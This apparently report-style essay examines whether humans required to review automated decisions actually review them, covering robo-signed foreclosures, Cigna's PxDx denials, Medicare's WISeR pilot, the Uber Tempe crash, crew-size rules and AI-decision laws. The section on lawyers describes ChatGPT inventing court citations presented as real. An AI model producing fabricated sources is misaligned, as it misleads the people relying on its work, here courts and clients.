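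GMAC paid Stephan a salary that did not depend on how many documents he or his department processed, so he had no financial reason of his own to hurry, but he had 400 new requests a day. A colleague had trained him for three days, with no written materials, and he believed that he was following company policy.

Other lenders worked similarly. A manager at Chase testified in *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell* that she and her fellow managers together signed about 18,000 documents a month. ProPublica reports that she lacked personal knowledge of what she signed, but claimed "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

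Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer in Maine, exposed the practice while defending a homeowner without pay. According to the ABA Journal, he had noticed Stephan's name on several documents and questioned him under oath. Stephan had given similar testimony in Florida six months earlier, but GMAC had continued foreclosing. In September 2010 the company suspended evictions in 23 states.

Cox's questioning established that Stephan had not checked most of what he swore to, but it did not establish how many of the foreclosures were wrong. In an announcement reprinted in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010), GMAC stressed that it began foreclosure only after many months of missed payments. Many of the borrowers probably owed the money. The missing review mattered most to borrowers who did not, or whose lender had the wrong papers.

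In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent company Ally, reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was relief for borrowers, such as reduced debts. The companies agreed that employees would sign affidavits only after reviewing the records themselves, and an independent monitor tested whether the companies complied. The settlement also prohibited paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste, although a fixed salary had not prevented haste at GMAC.

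### 1.2 seconds per claim

Many American states require a doctor employed by a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. California's rules call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours to review, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

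The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim did not match the list, software marked it for rejection, and a doctor signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many they had cleared. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

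Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, openly explained its economics. Normally, a nurse and then a doctor reviewed a claim before it was rejected, which could cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, paying the bill had cost Cigna less. PxDx made rejection cheap enough to be worthwhile, and Muney believed it had saved billions of dollars. He had earlier worked on a similar system at UnitedHealthcare.

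In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to reject 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and to save $2.4 million, or about $135 per rejection. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost nearly $3.6 million, more than Cigna stood to save. Cigna had been paying for the test without any review, so nominal review did not replace real review here. If a regulator had insisted on real review, Cigna might have just kept paying.

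Cigna also expected few patients to object. One of its documents estimated that 5 percent would appeal against a PxDx rejection.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a later statement to the trade publication InsuranceNewsNet, in which Cigna said that PxDx sped up payment for common, low-cost tests and used neither AI nor an algorithm. Cigna added that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care, and that most patients paid nothing extra even when it rejected the claim. Muney defended the rejections themselves, saying that the list identified unnecessary or even harmful care. Some of the 300,000 rejections may well have been correct, but a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could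 not have known whether rejecting it was correct.

### One appeal, and a lawsuit still in progress

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor, and the test had confirmed that he lacked the vitamin. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. He then used his right to an external review. A doctor who did not work for Cigna read his medical record and found the test necessary. Cigna paid, but the process had taken seven months.

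This required human review worked. The outside doctor had the file and did not answer to Cigna's managers. But van Terheyden had to ask for the review twice, and few patients with a $350 bill have his medical knowledge or persistence.

Some evidence suggests that appeals often succeed. When a US House committee asked Cigna for documents about PxDx, the committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that the government pays for) appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval. They won about 80 percent of these appeals, ProPublica reports. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80 percent of all refusals were wrong. These figures also cover requests made before treatment, whereas PxDx handled claims made afterward.

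Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Three patients dropped out because a Cigna medical officer swore that their claims had never gone through PxDx, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Patients usually can't see how an insurer processed their claims, so it is hard for them to prove that PxDx was used.

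The judge was less receptive to Cigna's argument that its doctors had made the decisions. The insurance plan said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Hilton quotes the judge's view that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling interpreted the plan's wording and let the case continue, but it did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law by using PxDx.

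By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and its witnesses were also testifying in a parallel case in Connecticut. The two sides proposed that the patients ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and that Cigna reply in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027, more than five years after the rejections ProPublica described.

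### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Several states have since passed laws about automated refusals. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician to make any refusal based on medical necessity. Washington's 2026 law requires a physician to review refusals by algorithm. Texas passed a stricter law in 2025 that, according to Khan, prohibits using algorithms to refuse healthcare benefits.

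It is unclear how much these laws would have changed at Cigna. Licensed doctors had signed every PxDx rejection, and Cigna denies that the system was an algorithm. A law that requires a clinician to make the decision mostly repeats what many states already expected in 2022. It may make a violation easier to prove, but an inspector still has to find out what the clinician did.

Some bills deal more directly with the conditions of review. Khan describes a proposed federal law that would let healthcare workers override software when they judge it best for the patient, and a California bill that would protect them from liability when an AI system causes harm. An early version of another California bill, on critical infrastructure, would have banned performance measures that push workers to accept a model's recommendation. A similar ban in health insurance could have applied to Cigna's monthly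 scorecards.

### Contractors who earn money from refusals

In January 2026, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began an experiment that combines required human review with an unusually direct financial incentive to refuse coverage. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, doctors in six states need advance approval for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. If they don't ask for it, a clinician reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The program affects about 6.4 million people, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026).

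Private technology companies handle the requests, and the government encourages them to use AI. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. CMS does not say how long a review should take.

The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves, up to 20 percent according to Terzo. CMS takes the average cost of the treatment in the region, subtracts a discount, applies the company's percentage, and adjusts the result for the accuracy and speed of the company's decisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the program's records, found that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. If a company's share for refusing a procedure were $200, it would still receive at least $180 with a poor score, but it would earn nothing for approving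 the procedure. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are instead paid for the cost of their reviews.

CMS has tried to counter this incentive. A company earns nothing for a refusal that a doctor or patient overturns, and it receives only one payment per patient for each treatment. It must also bear the cost of every resubmission, and doctors may resubmit without limit. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the program.

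These safeguards depend heavily on how often doctors contest refusals. If they contested one fifth of refusals and won 80 percent of those challenges, as Cigna's Medicare Advantage patients did, they would overturn 16 percent of all refusals. The company would keep its payment for the other 84 percent. Doctors may well contest WISeR refusals more often, since resubmitting a request is easier than filing a formal appeal.

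### What the first months of WISeR showed

In Texas, the companies approved 62 percent of requests initially and 84 percent after human review. The numbers come from a Washington Post analysis that EFF cited in its lawsuit, as summarised by the sleep-medicine association AASM. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that did not get initial approval, or 58 percent.

This may be the best evidence in any of these cases that required reviewers can make a large difference, and they did so even though their employer earned more from refusals. But the 58 percent is not necessarily an override rate, because the software may have sent some requests to a clinician when its result was uncertain, without recommending refusal. It is also unknown whether the clinicians were right about the 16 requests that still lacked approval. For comparison, Medicare Advantage plans approved 92 percent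 of requests nationally.

Experience elsewhere was worse. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to four of the six companies in the first three months. It told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. It also questioned the pattern of refusals at Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, which had sent blank or incomplete letters. According to EFF, Virtix refused more requests than it approved during those months.

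The total number of refusals is disputed. EFF says two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, while Terzo gives 5,944 for two companies, apparently from the same released records. Neither EFF nor Terzo explains the difference.

Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. The rule requires a clinician only for refusals, so approval is the easier option for a company that cannot yet review requests. This benefited patients in principle, but doctors in Ohio still complained of waiting weeks for an answer, and some described patients in tears from pain.

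The companies mostly blamed the rushed start. The Arizona contractor said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal officials argue advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous".

A study of health records found that patients in the six states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections in the first half of 2026 than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other treatments studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) quotes the lead researcher, Hannah Neprash, as saying that the team could not yet tell whether the missing care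 was wasteful or necessary.

Some of the fall may come from doctors who stopped proposing a treatment because they expected a refusal or a long wait. Reviewers never see those cases, so even perfect review of the requests they receive would not correct a doctor's mistaken decision not to propose treatment.

WISeR's future is uncertain. In July 2026 the US Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The program continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

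### Clerks and caseworkers

Public agencies do not profit from refusals as insurers do, but their reviewers may also change very few decisions. In 2014 Poland's labour offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, using a computer score based on an interview. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. The clerk who conducted the interview could change the assigned profile.

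Clerks changed about 0.6 percent of the profiles, according to figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, published after requesting official documents. The group's researchers reported that clerks lacked time, worried about how their superiors would react, and often considered the computer more objective than themselves.

It would be remarkable if a score based on a short questionnaire about a person's job prospects had been right in all of the other 99.4 percent of cases, especially since there is no agreed correct profile to compare it with. The figure may also miss some disagreement, because a clerk who expected the score to produce the wrong profile could have entered the interview answers differently.

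Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because ministers had decided by regulation matters that required a statute, including which data the offices collected. The government abandoned the system the following year, but not because clerks had failed to intervene.

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases officials should act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests and publicised them in 2024. According to the group, officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The Home Office responded that officials review every recommendation.

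Making people do extra work to disagree had only a small effect in Beck's experiment, and the Home Office documents do not show how often officials accept bad recommendations. Requiring reasons for rejections also has a legitimate purpose, because managers may want to know why officials distrust the tool. The Home Office could learn this without favouring acceptance by asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances and rejections.

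### Lawyers and invented citations

A lawyer who signs a court filing in the United States certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and legal arguments. Generative AI has tested this duty because it can cite cases that do not exist. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. The opposing side had been unable to find those cases.

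The case received worldwide publicity, but many others followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris who keeps a database of such incidents, had recorded about 500 by November 2025. He said that before the spring of that year he was seeing about two new cases a week, and that this had since risen to two or three a day. The total includes people who represented themselves and did not have a lawyer's professional duties.

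The number of court filings with invented citations kept growing despite sanctions. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines and embarrassment could hardly be effective deterrents when there were so many examples to cite. Sanctions may still have made lawyers more careful. Far more lawyers were using AI by then, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations could have fallen while the number rose. That share is unknown because nobody has counted the AI-assisted filings that contained no errors.

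This case fits the economic explanation least well. Suppose a brief has ten citations and it takes three minutes to confirm that each one exists. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour would save $150 by not checking. With a $5,000 fine, skipping the check loses money on average if the chance of being caught is above 3 percent, and the chance is surely higher when an opponent and a judge both have reason to look up the cases. Some lawyers skipped it anyway. Overconfidence in the software, or a deadline that evening, seems a better explanation than a calculated decision to save money. Larger fines may do little to deter lawyers who do not expect to be fined.

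### Who found out

At GMAC and Cigna, the organisation that wanted quick decisions also employed the reviewers and set their workload. Each file had the required signature, and at GMAC a notary's stamp, so anyone checking the paperwork would usually have found it complete. The Polish clerks did not work for a profit-making employer but still changed almost nothing, which suggests that a heavy workload and deference to the computer can be enough to keep reviewers from changing decisions.

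Outsiders exposed most of these practices. A homeowner's lawyer questioned Stephan, former employees and internal documents revealed PxDx, and campaigners requested the Polish and British records. CMS did better with WISeR and noticed problems within weeks, but mostly because letters were late or missing and doctors complained. A contractor that sent complete letters on time could refuse requests after only a glance and attract much less attention.

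| Case | Who employed or paid the reviewer | Time per case | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMAC affidavits | The company seeking foreclosure | About 72 seconds | A homeowner's lawyer |
| Cigna's PxDx | The insurer | 1.2 seconds on average | Former employees and internal documents |
| WISeR | A contractor paid from savings | Not published | Complaints, CMS letters and a lawsuit |
| Polish profiling | Public labour offices | Not published | A digital-rights group's requests |
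| Court filings | Usually the client | Varies | Opposing lawyers and judges |

These cases, like the UAE's counts of nominal hires, cannot show the failure rate, because journalists and lawyers looked for failures and may have missed many. PxDx ran for more than a decade before it became public, and insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems existed throughout the industry.

Proper review attracts much less notice. When a doctor reads a file and approves the claim, the patient has no reason to complain and reporters have no story. Even the Texas figures reached the public through criticism of WISeR. EFF cited them to show how many requests had failed at first, but they also show how many of those a clinician then approved.

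## What happened where a human operator was required?

An operator supervises a running machine, such as a vehicle, and can take control of it. Her presence is much easier to verify than a reviewer's work. A police officer can see through a windscreen whether anyone is in the driver's seat, whereas nobody outside Cigna could see how long its doctors spent on a claim. But an operator also has to stay attentive the whole time, and attention is harder to check than presence. A doctor who looks away for half a minute only finishes her review half a minute late, while a car at 45 miles per hour travels almost 2,000 feet in that time.

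### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car controlled by the company's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

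| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down toward the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and a driver watching the road could now see her |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
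| 0.2 | The delay ends, too late for braking to prevent the collision, so the system does not brake hard |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer away |

The system changed its classification of Herzberg several times. Each time it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

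Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms and to let the operator act if the danger was real. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar could interfere with Uber's. With both forms of braking suppressed, the car depended on Vasquez. In Volvo's simulations, the Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

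Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same road. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

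### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the recording, and it gave both jobs to the driver. The company told investigators that this allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

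The NTSB thought Uber had made testing less safe by removing the second person, even though that person's main job was to take notes. A second person might notice a hazard that the driver had missed, and her presence reminded the driver to stay attentive to the job. The remaining operator now also had to look away from the road to use the tablet. She would presumably also have found it harder to stream a television show for 40 minutes with a colleague beside her.

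Uber also checked on its operators by filming them as they drove. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The move to one operator per car removed the colleague most likely to make such a report. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone ban. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

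Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. If she often drove as she did that night, a supervisor who watched a few minutes of video from any shift would probably have noticed.

The NTSB attributed her distraction partly to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. Something similar happens to reviewers who seldom see an error. Uber had not taken effective measures against this complacency. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Its engineers worked with Volvo to solve the radar problem,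 and the emergency braking stayed on.

Under a 2015 executive order, Arizona required that somebody be able to direct the car's movement if necessary, but that person did not have to be in the car. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies that tested empty cars to state in writing that the cars could reach a safe condition after a failure. Companies with a person on board were exempt, so Uber filed no statement. Some AI disclosure bills similarly drop a duty once a person is involved. A statement from Uber might not have helped much, because Arizona had no process for verifying it.

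### The moral crumple zone

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County. In a letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and returned the case for further review. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family long before then, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

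In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that after Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

The case is a leading example of a moral crumple zone, in which a worker takes the blame when a system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the worker similarly protects the technology's reputation. Engineers, managers and software share control, but responsibility stays with the last person who could have intervened. US aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though the autopilot controls it for most of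 a typical flight.

Elish expects this to happen mainly after highly publicised accidents, when people want an explanation before investigators have one. Within days of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. In that case, the manufacturer was blamed. The overdoses had become public slowly, after months of inquiries, and the technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned.

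Vasquez fits the description only partly. She could have looked up, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. A driver who watched television in an ordinary car would also be at fault. But she did not control the empty seat beside her, the delayed braking or the unwatched recordings, all of which the NTSB criticised. Uber also faced consequences, closing its Tempe operation and stopping tests on public roads for nine months, but only Vasquez was criminally punished.

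### How many people does a train need?

Disputes over required operators are much older on the railways. A steam locomotive needed a fireman to feed the fire and tend the boiler. Diesel locomotives did not, but American unions kept firemen on them, arguing that the engineer needed a second lookout. The railroads called this featherbedding, or paying people for unnecessary work. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration, and the arbitrators let the railroads eliminate about 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, mostly as the people in those jobs left. Some state laws on minimum crew sizes lasted longer, and the Supreme Court upheld those of Arkansas in 1968.

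Crews continued to shrink, from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). A two-person crew has an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. More recently, some railroads have begun running trains with one person.

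In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) asked an advisory committee to study crew sizes, but its members could not agree. The agency proposed a two-person minimum in 2016. In 2019 it withdrew the proposal and tried to override state laws on crew size. A federal appeals court struck down the withdrawal in 2021. The FRA proposed a minimum again in 2022, and more than 98.5 percent of some 13,500 public comments supported it. Reuters attributes the rule to a campaign by organised labour and to scrutiny of the railroads after a toxic derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023.

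The final rule took effect in June 2024. It requires two crew members by default, with exceptions that depend on a railroad's size and cargo:

- Smaller railroads may keep one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule began, even with hazardous cargo.
- They may also start new ones without hazardous cargo, if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety measures.
- The largest railroads, and any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous cargo with one person, must first convince the FRA that this would be at least as safe as using two.

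The required safety measures include an alerter, which sounds an alarm if the engineer does nothing for a certain period and stops the train if the inactivity continues. It checks for activity, which is a rough substitute for attention. The rule itself requires no such check on the second person, who apparently does not have to be in the controlling cab.

Six railroads and two trade associations sued over the rule. On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one, so it remains in force. The Biden administration had written the rule, and the engineers' union BLET gave the Trump administration "full credit" for defending it in court.

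### Are two people safer?

The court had to decide only whether the FRA had acted reasonably, which is a much easier test to pass. It did not find that two people are safer than one. The majority accepted research on how crew members work together, as well as first-hand accounts. In one account, a former engineer said that a small child on the track did not respond to the horn and bell, and that the conductor saved the child by running out onto the front of the locomotive and signalling.

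The dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, pointed out that the FRA had not identified any accident caused by having one person instead of two. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. The FRA also cited a North Dakota collision in which the crew limited the damage from an oil fire, but the two trains had crews of two and three and still collided. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews have operated safely and that safety was a pretext.

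The FRA's accident statistics are also weak support. The rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022. But nearly all large freight trains had at least two people on board during those years, so the increase provides little evidence about trains with only one.

Better data would take a long time to collect. Suppose catastrophic accidents happen once every 100 million miles with two-person crews and twice as often with one-person crews. If one-person trains covered five million miles a year, they would have one such accident every ten years on average, instead of one every 20. Researchers would need many decades to tell these rates apart. The majority therefore thought it unreasonable to make the FRA wait for crashes. But the same lack of data makes it hard for a railroad to prove that one person is as safe as two, so the result depends heavily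 on who has the burden of proof. In 2019 the FRA treated the missing evidence as a reason not to regulate, and in 2024 it put the burden on the largest railroads.

The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. It left out wages, reasoning that the large railroads already used two-person crews. The railroads objected that they would have switched to one person. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, the court gave little weight to the predicted savings, partly because the FRA might still approve one-person crews. The wages the railroads hoped to save are probably the larger cost, since the companies would hardly have gone to court over $660,000 a year for the whole industry.

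### The cockpit

Airline cockpits have also lost people to automation. Many early jets carried a flight engineer, who managed the engines and other systems. As aircraft makers automated this work, pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpit. In 1981, however, a presidential task force concluded that new jets could fly safely with two. US rules still require at least two pilots on an airline flight.

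The second pilot adds some safety just by being there, because she can land the aircraft if the first falls ill. The FRA made a similar argument about an engineer who becomes unresponsive. Catching a colleague's mistake is more demanding. Air France Flight 447 had three pilots when it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew misunderstood what was happening. Elish argues that heavy automation had given the pilots too little practice at flying by hand. She notes that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts, but accepts that automation has made flying significantly safer overall.

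### Vehicles with nobody on board

Rules for driverless vehicles, by contrast, have moved away from requiring a human operator. California's legislature twice voted to require a trained person on board heavy driverless trucks, with strong support from the Teamsters union. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bills in 2023 and 2024, arguing that state regulators could already oversee the technology. Arizona has allowed cars with nobody inside since 2015.

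A company may still want a person on board for reasons of its own. In May 2025, Aurora began hauling freight in Texas in trucks with nobody inside. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the trucks' manufacturer, Paccar, had asked for one. Aurora said the observer would not drive and was not needed for safety.

Most driverless services instead rely on remote staff, who give guidance when a vehicle gets stuck. Cruise said in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars received help 2 to 4 percent of the time. If an assistant costs $40 an hour and covers 20 cars, human help costs $2 per car per hour, compared with $40 for an onboard operator. The railway rule also exempts remote-controlled trains, though their remote operators drive them.

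Sharing an assistant works only if the cars rarely need help at the same moment. If each of 20 cars needs help 3 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 12 percent of the time. In practice, their problems are not independent. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many Waymo cars asked for confirmation at once that some waited in the road for an answer. Limiting how many cars each assistant covers would help, at some cost.

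No such limit would have saved Herzberg. A remote assistant generally responds to a request from the vehicle, and Uber's system did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Remote staff can help when the software detects a situation it cannot handle, but the software has to handle sudden dangers safely without them.

### Why some requirements lasted

Unions defended the firemen, the flight engineers and the two-person train crew, but lost the first two disputes, so union support seems to help but not to be enough. Machines took over the specific technical jobs of the firemen and flight engineers, leaving only the general argument that another pair of eyes is useful. The conductor still does physical work that automation does not, such as setting hand brakes and helping to clear a blocked road crossing for an ambulance. However, the firemen's union made much the same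 safety argument as today's train crews, and crews have shrunk by more than half since then, so supporters of the present rule should explain why two is the right crew size if five was not.

Accidents also keep these rules in place. A train explosion in a town is on the news that evening and legislators ask who was driving, while a wrongly refused insurance claim harms one patient at a time and may never be discovered. Fear of train accidents can preserve a requirement even if it would not have prevented them, as the dispute over Lac-Mégantic suggests.

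Pilots, engineers and conductors could lose the federal qualifications their jobs require, so they have a personal reason to resist an employer who asks them to cut corners. Uber's operators needed only an ordinary driving licence.

Finally, a railroad would find it hard to fake a second crew member, because the engineer would know that the conductor was missing, and dispatchers and the union might too. A nominal operator in the Gulf sense, someone who exists only on the payroll, is therefore very unlikely. But an operator can still be present and inattentive, as Uber's was. A rule that counts people works best where their presence is useful in itself, such as when a pilot collapses or someone has to set a hand brake. It works less well where safety depends on a person watching a machine that hardly ever fails, because an inspector who sees the operator in the seat learns very little about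 whether the operator pays attention.

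## Can the law tell a real reviewer from a nominal one?

A Gulf employer that makes a nominal hire meets its quota but remains subject to it. But a firm that adds a nominal reviewer can sometimes escape a law, because some laws on automated decisions apply only when no person takes part.

### Laws that a person can switch off

The best-known example is Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions that are "solely" automated and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging people's behaviour by automated processing alone.

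European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition with three exceptions. A firm may fully automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must provide the safeguards described earlier, such as human intervention on request. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

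A nominal reviewer may cost less than these safeguards. If a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and 3 percent of applicants ask for a person to reconsider, those 3,000 reviews would cost $90,000 at half an hour each and $60 an hour. Paying someone the same rate to glance at every application for ten seconds would cost about $17,000. The lender could then tell applicants that Article 22 did not apply to them, and it would no longer need to fit within one of the exceptions.

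The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn, had the same weakness as Article 22. It would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI, but it excluded systems in which a person played a role. Wilson and colleagues point out that this gave firms a reason to describe a system as having a human in the loop without explaining what the human did.

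### New York's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers tools that produce a score or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" a human decision, but it does not require a human reviewer.

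The city's rules interpret that phrase narrowly. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. An employer whose recruiter considers the score alongside each candidate's CV can therefore decide that the law does not apply. If the recruiter in fact rejects everyone with a low score, the candidates are unlikely to find out.

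Few employers have published audits. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such tools, and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot distinguish an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

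The city's own inspectors had trouble too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

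If all 17 cases were real violations, the department detected about 6 percent of them, close to the 5 percent chance of detection assumed in the earlier example of a million automated decisions. The chance for a typical employer would be lower, because the department never examined most employers. The department had particular difficulty when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit, and an employer that had declared itself exempt would disclose neither. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

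### Tests that look past the form

European regulators anticipated the nominal reviewer in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful, and a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. The regulators also advise firms to record how far a person is involved and at what stage.

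In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said that a risk team in Kraków had investigated them, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. But the appeal court treated the team's involvement as little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that these employees had the qualifications and knowledge to influence the outcome.

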